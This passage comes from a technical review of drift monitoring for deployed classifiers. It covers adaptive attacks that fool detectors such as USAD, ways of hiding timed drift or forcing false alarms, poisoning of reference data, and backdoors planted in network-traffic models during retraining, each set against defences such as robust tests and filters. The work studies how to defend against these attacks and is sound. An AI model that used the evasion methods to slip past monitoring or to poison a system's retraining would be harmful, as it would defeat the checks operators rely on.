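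The other statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures stability. The detector adds random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary together. It then uses MMD to compare these patterns between the windows. USAD combines the two statistics, giving less weight to information they share, and sets its threshold with a permutation test at the 5% level.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD mainly on CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. When every image in the new window was adversarial, USAD detected the attack every time with 10 images. An MMD test on the same internal features detected it 29% of the time with 10 images and 83% with 50. The best of the other MMD methods detected it 75% of the time with 10 images.

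They then attacked the detectors directly, with a version of PGD designed to fool the classifier and lower the detector's statistic at the same time. This adaptive attack was partly inspired by a 2022 paper by Kaya and colleagues on generating adversarial examples to evade statistical detectors. The table compares ordinary PGD with the adaptive attack, which targeted each detector separately.

| Detector | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
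|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% → 19% | 100% → 33% | 100% → 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% → 39% | 83% → 71% | 100% → 91% |
| USAD | 100% → 82% | 100% → 99.8% | 100% → 100% |

USAD resists attack much better than either of its parts does alone. This may be because an attacker who has to suppress two signals at once has less freedom, but the search for attacks may also have been less effective against the combined statistic.

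A different adaptive attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools both classifier and detector, gave a less reassuring result. It follows the approach of Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. With 50 images, USAD detected only 45% of the batches, even though every image in them was adversarial. PFD, a recent detector that judges images individually, caught none of the altered images, so Zhou and colleagues fairly conclude that USAD is more robust. The attack's evasion step may not be the main reason for USAD's low detection rate. In a separate test with 50 images, the variance discrepancy also detected only 45% of batches from an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, perhaps because the changes are so small.

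USAD also loses power quickly when clean images dilute the attack. With windows of 50 and the original PGD attack, it detected 90% of the batches when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. The variance discrepancy alone detected 78% at the 20% share. The next table gives USAD's detection rates for lower shares of adversarial images, using a stronger attack with a limit of 8/255 and a reference set of 100 clean images.

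| Adversarial share | 50 new images | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

None of the methods was much use when only one image in a window of 50 (2%) was adversarial. USAD raised an alarm for such windows no more often than its false-alarm rate allows for clean ones. MMD tests did worse at a share of 10%.

The small reference set is part of the reason. By the 1/ε² rule, if the adversarial share halves, the sum 1/n + 1/m, for a reference of n images and a window of m, has to fall to a quarter to keep the same detection rate. A 10% share with 50 new images gives a sum of 0.03 and a detection rate of 65%. Detecting a 5% share equally well would require a sum of 0.0075, but the 100 reference images alone contribute 0.01, so no number of new images would be enough. An operator with thousands of clean images could probably do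 better, though Zhou and colleagues kept the reference at 100 in this test.

USAD needs access to the classifier's internals, so it suits the company that runs a model better than a customer who only receives its answers. It is also fairly slow, because the classifier has to process 200 noisy copies of each image. Testing 10 new images against 100 reference images took about 0.64 seconds. Using half as many copies reduced this to 0.37 seconds with similar power.

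### Attackers who probe the classifier

Most attackers can't see a model's internal features and have to learn from its answers. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a simulated attack of this kind, called Anchor Points. The attacker starts with one sample, searches outwards from it and submits each variation to the classifier. Variations that the classifier accepts as legitimate become anchor points. The attacker then blends pairs of anchor points and adds small random changes to create a large, varied set of attack samples.

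An attack made up of many related samples gives a drift monitor more evidence than a single adversarial input does. Because the attack depends on the classifier's answers, a defender can also influence the drift by choosing a different classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic criticise their own MD3 method for ignoring this. MD3 monitors the region where the classifier is uncertain, which for some classifiers is where several models trained on different features disagree. An attacker who has learned how the system behaves may be able to avoid that region.

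The Predict-Detect framework, proposed as an alternative, is a group of models designed from the start to include detection. It provides "honeypots", regions of the feature space where hostile samples may collect and experts can label them. In tests on simulated attack streams, it detected adversarial drift that conventional methods using few labels missed, and it needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average. The researchers generated the attacks themselves, so the tests don't show how well the framework would work against an attacker who had studied it.

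Sethi and Kantardzic also recommend accepting a classifier that is slightly easier to evade if this keeps attacks detectable, contrary to the usual advice to make evasion as hard as possible. An attacker who learns enough about the training data can copy legitimate samples so closely that the two classes overlap. Retraining on the same features can't then separate them, so the defender has to find new features, which takes a lot of manual work. Their recommendation is reasonable when the operator can respond quickly, unless a single successful attack would do serious damage.

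Detectors that monitor errors should in principle notice a successful evasion attack, because it causes errors. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) attacked five stream-learning models that classify traffic from internet-connected devices. The attacker moves one feature at a time by a fifth of its range and keeps a change only if it causes a misclassification. The accuracy of one model, Leveraging Bagging, fell from 99.6% to 83.4%. After adversarial training, in which the model also learned from altered records, its accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.5%.

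In the same study, adversarial training reduced the number of EDDM alarms from 10 to 7 for Leveraging Bagging and from 11 to 6 for a simple decision tree. These counts are weak evidence of whether EDDM can detect attacks, because the models appear to have been processing unaltered records at the time. Nwokoye and colleagues attacked the finished models in a separate test. They warn that fewer alarms don't show better adaptation, since the adversarially trained version of Leveraging Bagging had lower and less stable accuracy on the stream.

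A rough calculation suggests that DDM would detect the attack quickly if it came during monitoring, but only if somebody supplied the correct labels just as quickly. Suppose Leveraging Bagging has made 4 errors in 1,000 records, which puts DDM's drift threshold at about 0.010. If every following record is an altered one and the model gets 16.6% of them wrong, DDM's error statistic would be expected to cross the threshold after about 21 records. Labels may be hard to get that quickly in network monitoring, where the classifier is usually there to work out which records are attacks.

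### Finding the cause of an alarm

All of these detectors test whether something has changed, and an attack is only one possible cause. An alarm could also come from a new kind of customer or a dirty camera lens. Each cause calls for a different response. Retraining, for example, suits a new kind of customer but not an attack.

The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to whether it is an attack. Grosse and colleagues also found that blurring MNIST images, a harmless change, gave an MMD of 1.02, compared with 0.60 for the stronger FGSM setting. An out-of-focus camera could therefore look like a more serious attack than a real one. A second measure might help, such as the energy distance, which is based on average distances between samples. It rose from 131 to 214 under the same FGSM attack but was 129 for the blurred images. However, this is one comparison on one dataset, and an attacker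 could presumably aim to produce the same pattern as blur.

Zhou and colleagues tested a natural change more directly with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. The variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of these harmless batches and the covariance discrepancy 7.8%, compared with the intended 5%. The attack produced much larger values, so with the threshold raised to flag only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, both statistics still detected more than 99% of the attacked batches. However, the researchers knew which harmless change to allow for, and the attacked batches contained only adversarial images. A stronger natural change, or clean images mixed into the attacked batches, would narrow the gap between harmless and attacked values.

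When attacks are rare, most alarms will have some other cause, even with a good threshold. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains an attack and the detector always catches it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 50 clean windows trigger an alarm for each attacked one, so about 2% of alarms come from attacks. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises that share to about 9%.

Drift monitoring is harder in network security because hostile and legitimate behaviour change at the same time. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, point out that a defence that waits to measure drift always reacts late to an opponent who chooses when the change happens. They also note that some detectors raise an alarm about the data as a whole, while others track each feature separately and leave the interpretation to an analyst. Tracking features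 separately gives the analyst a place to start. If only one sensor's readings have changed, a fault is a plausible first guess.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published advice on AI data security that treats data drift and maliciously modified data as separate risks. The distinction helps organisations plan for both, but organisations can't use it to tell which one has occurred. Adversarial drift, as Sethi and Kantardzic use the term, fits both categories.

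Some responses to an alarm are sensible before anyone knows its cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest slowing traffic from the source, switching on more resource-intensive checks or sending the inputs to a person. USAD can also rank the inputs in a suspicious window by their contribution to the alarm, although its guarantee against false alarms covers only the window as a whole. These measures take some time and money if the change turns out to be harmless, but a model that has already retrained on an attacker's samples is harder to fix.

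## Can a drift monitor be made hard to game?

An operator can make an attack harder by removing something it depends on, such as knowledge of the window length, the ability to place samples in the reference window or control over a large share of the samples. Other measures limit what hostile samples can do once they get in. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some that prevent false alarms make real drift easier to hide.

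### Several window schemes at once

Timed drift stays hidden only if its averages match in every pair of windows the detector compares. A second detector with different windows adds more pairs, so the drift has to evade both detectors, as Hinder and colleagues point out. With a sliding reference window, a detector with windows of 100 emails misses patterns that repeat every 100 emails, and one with windows of 150 misses patterns that repeat every 150. To evade both, a pattern has to repeat every 50 emails. If the windows hold 100 and 101 emails, no changing pattern in an endless stream can keep its averages exactly matched for both detectors.

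Mixing types of reference also helps. In the experiment by Hinder and colleagues, each of the five streams escaped at least one detector, but none escaped both a growing and a sliding reference. The researchers ran the detectors separately and did not test a combined monitor.

Combining tests reduces sensitivity only slightly. If two KS tests split a 5% false-alarm rate, the gap needed to raise an alarm for windows of 1,000 emails rises from 0.061 to 0.066, and with ten tests it rises to 0.077. However, an attacker who wants a false alarm only has to set off one of the ten. A combination also can't detect patterns that switch every few emails, because these barely change the average of any long window.

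### Random window lengths and test times

An attacker who designs a schedule for a known window length has more trouble if the operator keeps changing the length. Suppose the attacker alternates 50 short emails with 50 long ones to fool adjacent windows of 100, and the operator picks a new length between 100 and 200 at random every day. For any length from 122 to 174, the expected KS gap exceeds the 5% threshold at some point as the windows move through the stream. Those are about half of the possible lengths, so the chance that the operator picks none of them in five days is about 2%.

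The attacker can respond by switching faster. If the pattern changes every ten emails, the expected gap stays below the threshold for any window longer than about 27 emails. Random window lengths therefore mainly prevent an attacker from hiding long stretches of changed data. Hinder and colleagues attacked only windows of known length, so they didn't test this protection.

Random test times help a detector that compares complete blocks, since the attacker no longer knows where a block begins and can't balance its contents in advance. But they also lengthen the delay before a change is tested. With an average of one test a day, the mean delay is half a day if the tests run at the same time every day and a full day if they run at completely random times.

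### A frozen and verified reference

A frozen reference prevents an attacker from gradually moving the baseline or getting samples into it after an alarm. It doesn't stop an attacker from reordering familiar samples, and it causes repeated alarms after any lasting, harmless change. The operator will eventually have to replace the reference, which gives the attacker an opportunity to get samples into the new one.

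Checking a random sample of the proposed reference limits the risk. If an analyst checks 59 emails and finds none hostile, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the reference is hostile. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean emails, or nearly four days of work at the earlier estimate of 80 labels a day. These figures hold only if the analyst recognises every hostile email, which is doubtful for emails that look harmless but contain a hidden pattern.

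### Limits on each source

An operator can also limit how many samples one source contributes to a window. If each sender may contribute at most 5 of the 1,000 emails, an attacker needs ten accounts to supply 50. This makes both bursts and steady injection harder, but only if accounts are hard to get. A limit per email address does little when addresses are free, so a limit per verified customer or paid domain is harder to get around.

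The limit distorts the data when a few legitimate senders dominate. If a newsletter company normally supplies 200 of the 1,000 emails, the window keeps only five, and the detector becomes much less sensitive to changes in that company's mail. The operator has to apply the same limit to the reference, or the limit will look like drift.

In Kloft and Laskov's web-traffic simulation, the poisoning failed when the attacker controlled a slightly smaller share of the traffic. But they set that share directly and didn't test whether a limit on each source could keep it that low.

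### A test that allows for altered samples

Suppose these limits lead the operator to believe that an attacker controls at most 50 emails in a window of 1,000. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, show how to build such a number into a two-sample test. Their attacker may pick any r samples from the two windows and replace them with anything. The test, dcMMD, keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% even so:

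1. It computes the MMD between the two windows.
2. It shuffles the samples between the windows many times, recomputes the MMD each time, and finds the value q that only 5% of the results exceed.
3. It works out Δ, the most that the MMD can change when one sample changes. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, this is at most √2/n, where n is the size of the smaller window.
4. It raises an alarm only if the original MMD exceeds q + 2rΔ.

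The factor of two is there because an attacker who alters r samples can raise the original MMD by up to rΔ and also lower the shuffled values, and therefore q, by up to rΔ.

With r = 50 and n = 1,000, the extra allowance is 0.141, while chance alone produces an average MMD of at most about 0.045, so the test becomes much less sensitive. Schrab and Kim prove that it still detects a real change with near certainty in large samples if the MMD of the untouched data exceeds the shuffled value by more than 4rΔ. Half of this margin covers the raised threshold, and the other half covers the attacker's ability to hide the change.

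Schrab and Kim also show that the smallest difference the test reliably detects is, apart from constants and the chosen error rates, the larger of 1/√n and r/n. While r is below the order of √n, which is about 32 for windows of 1,000, longer windows improve sensitivity at the same rate as without an attacker. They call robustness in this range free, but this refers only to the rate, since the threshold still rises by 2rΔ. Once r is larger, r/n dominates, and longer windows stop helping if the attacker's share of the samples stays the same. They prove that no test can lower the smallest detectable difference by more than a constant factor.

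In the experiments, the ordinary MMD test always raised an alarm once some samples were corrupted. The new test kept its alarm rate below 5% when up to r samples were corrupted, with r as high as 800 out of 2,000 in artificial data and 300 out of 1,000 in film reviews. Its detection rate then rose quickly to 100%, though sometimes only when far more than r samples were corrupted. The corruption was crude, with replacement values in the artificial data lying 10,000 standard deviations from the originals. The proof also covers subtler attacks, so the experiments mainly show how cautious the test is.

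The guarantee doesn't cover slight changes to every sample, such as Xu and colleagues' altered dog pictures or ordinary day-to-day variation. Liu and Briol (2024) study the related problem of testing whether data come from a mild perturbation of a given model, and show that existing kernel tests of fit are not robust to such perturbations.

Schrab and Kim built a second test in the same way to check whether two variables are independent. DAWIDD looks for drift by testing whether data are independent of their arrival times, so an operator could in principle use Schrab and Kim's second test for that step. The resulting detector would resist timed drift and tolerate up to r altered samples. Schrab and Kim don't apply their tests to streams.

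### Preventing false alarms makes drift easier to hide

The trade-off is easiest to see with a KS test. With 1,000 emails in each window, altering one email changes the gap by at most 0.001, so altering 50 changes it by at most 0.05. The operator can rule out forced alarms by raising the threshold from 0.061 to 0.111, because a gap that would have been below 0.061 without the attacker can't reach 0.111.

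But the attacker can also use the 50 emails to shrink a real gap. A gap of 0.15 becomes 0.10, which is now too small to trigger an alarm. Only gaps above about 0.16 before tampering are sure to trigger an alarm.

| Alarm threshold | Can 50 altered emails force an alarm? | Largest gap they can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.061 | Almost always | 0.111 |
| 0.111 | In at most 5% of comparisons | 0.161 |

These gaps are measured between samples, so they vary around the true difference between the distributions. The true difference has to be about 0.20 for the monitor to catch a change at least 95% of the time despite the attacker.

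The KS calculation adds rΔ only once because its critical value comes from a formula that the attacker can't influence. If the operator found the critical value by shuffling the windows, as Schrab and Kim do, the threshold would be about 0.16 and only gaps above about 0.26 would be sure to cause an alarm.

Lowering the threshold to catch hidden drift doesn't work at this window size. The threshold would have to be 0.011 to guarantee an alarm for every untampered gap above 0.061. Random variation alone produces an average gap of 0.039, so nearly every comparison would raise an alarm.

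Longer windows help only up to a point. If the windows hold 10,000 emails and the attacker still controls 5% of them, the threshold is 0.069 and gaps of up to 0.119 can stay hidden. The largest hidden gap never falls below 0.10, twice the attacker's share, however long the windows are. But if a cap on emails from each source keeps the attacker to 50 in total, the threshold falls to 0.024 and the largest hidden gap to 0.029.

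An operator could avoid part of the trade-off by using two thresholds. A person would review the data when the gap is between 0.061 and 0.111, and only a larger gap could start automatic retraining. This preserves some sensitivity, but an attacker could use it to waste the reviewers' time.

### Attackers who see the data first

Schrab and Kim's guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every sample before choosing which to alter. An attacker who has to choose in advance may be easier to defend against. In the earlier KS example, an attacker who could see the statistic had to switch only about half as many emails to force an alarm.

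The advantage can be larger when the data have many features. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, compare the two attackers on a standard problem. The clean samples follow a bell curve in each of d features, and the test has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least a distance κ away. With an attacker who controls a share ε of the samples and sees the others first, the test needs about

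max(√d/κ², dε²/κ⁴)

samples. If the attacker has to commit in advance, it needs about

max(√d/κ², dε³/κ⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/κ^(8/3), dε/κ²)).

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With a million features, κ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, they give about 1,000,000 samples for the first attacker and 215,000 for the second. Without an attacker, about 100,000 would be enough.

The simplest test for this problem averages the samples and checks how far the average is from zero. In clean data, random variation moves the average slightly in some direction. An attacker who sees the data can send samples that push it further the same way. An attacker who must choose samples before seeing the data will almost certainly miss that direction when there are many features. Canonne and colleagues note that one corrupted sample can be enough to fool this test, even after the operator removes obvious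 outliers.

Their result also holds for an attacker who can only add samples, as is usually the case for a spammer. They suggest that keeping data secret may therefore be a partial defence. For a drift monitor, this would mean hiding the reference window and the current statistic as well as the alarms.

The two attackers are equally strong in some cases. Estimating the mean, instead of testing whether it has moved, takes about d/κ² samples against either attacker. For testing with fast algorithms, Canonne and colleagues give evidence, based on a large class of them, that the weaker attacker forces the tester to use as many samples as the stronger one does. They also provide a fast test that works against the stronger attacker with about that many samples. An operator limited to fast methods may therefore gain little from assuming that the attacker can't see the data.

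Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the simpler problem of choosing between two known distributions. They prove that an attacker who sees the data is about as strong as one who commits in advance but controls a slightly larger share of the samples. A standard robust method for this problem limits how strongly any one sample can count for either distribution, so a few extreme samples can't decide the result. The equivalence applies to a monitor that looks for one known type of attack. A drift detector usually doesn't know what the new distribution will look like, so the results of Canonne and colleagues are more relevant to it.

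Vallinayagam and colleagues construct cases in which a small increase in the share ε sharply raises the number of samples needed. An operator who slightly overestimates the share may then collect many more samples than necessary, while a slight underestimate can make the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to nearly 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to err on the high side when estimating the share. Li and Yu's ARC also depends on such an estimate.

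### Sequential tests for harmful drift

Newer monitors test whether a change harms the model, rather than whether the data have changed at all, and they account for repeated checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. The monitor raises an alarm when the model's average error since deployment is clearly higher than its original error plus a tolerance. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long it runs.

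The original method needs many correct labels. Zhang and colleagues need fewer because they have a second model label the rest of the data and then correct for its mistakes. Suppose that, according to the second model's labels, a spam filter misclassifies 4% of new emails. On 100 emails with correct labels, the filter makes 8 errors, but the second model's labels would show only 5. The monitor adds the missing three percentage points to the 4% and estimates an error rate of 7%. In tests on images, language models and telecommunications, their method was more accurate and faster than existing ones.

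The guarantee applies to the whole stream, including the attacker's samples, so it doesn't rule out false drift. If an attacker sends many emails that the filter misclassifies, the average error rises, and the alarm is correct by the test's definition even though the legitimate source hasn't changed.

It doesn't prevent hidden drift either, because the average covers the model's entire time in use. Suppose the filter has misclassified 2% of 100,000 emails and the tolerance is two percentage points. If its error rate then jumps to 10%, the average takes about 33,000 more emails to pass 4%. Restarting the monitor regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart needs its own allowance for false alarms.

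The correction also assumes that the labelled emails are a random sample of those arriving at that time. An attacker who can predict which emails will get labels can behave well in those and badly in the rest. Choosing which emails to label at random after they arrive prevents this, as long as the attacker can't supply the labels.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses bets instead of an overall average. The monitor bets against the claim that the expected error at each step, given everything that has happened so far, is at most a chosen level. If that level is 5%, the monitor could multiply its wealth by 1.95 after each error and by 0.95 after each correct answer. As with the betting method described earlier, raising an alarm when wealth reaches 20 times the initial stake limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

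This guarantee holds even if an attacker reacts to earlier results, provided the expected error never exceeds 5%. An attacker who can cause errors breaks that condition and can force an alarm with five errors in a row at the start. After 1,000 emails with 50 errors, the wealth has fallen so far that an alarm takes 28 consecutive errors, twice as many as for DDM in the earlier example. A long stable period makes a false alarm harder to cause but also delays the detection of a real change. Timans and colleagues adjust the size of the bets as the stream goes on, so these numbers would differ for their monitor, which also needs a correct label after every decision.

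Some sequential tests explicitly allow for corrupted data. The test in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) remains valid when an attacker reacts to earlier samples and shifts the distribution of each new one by up to a share ε. The operator has to set ε in advance, and it must be less than half the distance between the two distributions. With ε = 5%, the probability of some event must differ between them by more than 10 percentage points, the same limit as for the KS test with very long windows.

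*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a paper on rigged leaderboards, points out that a limit on contamination at every step can't describe bursts. During a burst the attacker may control some samples completely, so the limit ε would have to be 1. Any data would then be consistent with no change, and the test could do no better than raise alarms at its false-alarm rate. The paper also cites a proof that no useful confidence interval can remain valid under continuous monitoring unless the operator knows some limit on the contamination.

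Schrab and Kim's limit of r samples covers a burst, but their guarantee is for one comparison. An operator can extend it to repeated comparisons with the Bonferroni correction. For a year of daily KS tests, allowing for 50 altered emails in each comparison raises the threshold from 0.098 to 0.148, and gaps of up to 0.198 can stay hidden.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) comes closer to what an operator wants to know, because it counts an alarm as false if the mean of the legitimate data has not yet changed. Its attacker can vary the contamination over time, as in Li and Yu's model. But the paper assumes independent samples, which excludes an attacker who chooses each sample in response to earlier ones.

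### Between the alarm and the new model

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which builds on the same labelled test as Zhang and colleagues, suggests that a harmful shift may be a reason to take the model offline and retrain it. If an attacker caused the alarm, retraining immediately may be what they want. A person who first checks which sources contributed to the alarm may notice that most of the unusual samples came from a few new accounts. This check delays the response to real drift, and frequent alarms can wear reviewers down. Inspecting some samples at random also makes it harder for an attacker to predict what the reviewers will see.

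Labels from trusted staff can reveal changes that are hidden in the inputs. In the earlier example with large attachments, checking a few blocked messages would probably have shown that most were now legitimate.

The operator can also keep the old model and compare it with the new one before switching. This can prevent the operator from replacing a good model with a clearly worse one in response to false drift. If each model is tested on its own sample, distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 5% one with 80% power takes about 430 labels per model. The total of about 860 labels would take nearly 11 days to collect at 80 labels a day. Testing both models on the same emails usually requires fewer labels.

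A drift monitor can't reliably find a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the answer an attacker wants. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, put such a pattern into 5% of the harmless training samples for a network-traffic classifier. In the eight models they selected for study, 77% to 86% of the attacks succeeded, but accuracy on clean data was still between 97% and 99.5%, so checking against trusted labels for ordinary traffic would have shown nothing unusual. Running the old model alongside the new one could help, because the old model may still classify malware with the pattern as malicious. Real drift also makes the two models disagree, so somebody would have to check the disagreements.

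Yudin and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned samples while keeping those that reflect real drift. They replaced some of each sample's most important features with values from known malware, repeated this 100 times, and measured how much the model's raw score for malware changed. If a backdoor had been keeping the score low, damaging the backdoor's pattern should change the score sharply.

In one model, where Gmail traffic served as the drift, replacing 100 features changed the score by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for other clean traffic. Across the models, the filter worked best with a cut-off of about 140% to 160%. The Gmail average is so close to this cut-off that the filter could discard many of the new samples the model needs to learn from. When traffic from the Tinba botnet served as the drift, its scores changed no more than those of other clean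 traffic, which made the poisoned samples easier to separate.

An earlier filter called DUBIOUS detected 96% of the poisoned samples in the network data, but it also flagged so much harmless traffic that its overall error rate was 32%. On the Gmail samples its error rate rose to 72%, worse than guessing. In a second experiment, on Android malware with 2% poisoned data, the new method again produced the largest changes for poisoned samples and the second largest for drift, while CADE couldn't reliably distinguish the two.

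The filter is weak when poisoned samples first arrive. Yudin and colleagues assume that the model already contains the backdoor, which they describe as the worst case for the defender. But a model that hasn't learned the backdoor's pattern shouldn't react when the filter damages that pattern. An operator could run the filter on a trial model trained on the new samples, though this requires extra training. Yudin and colleagues didn't retrain any model after filtering, so it's unclear how many poisoned samples a filter can miss before the backdoor returns.
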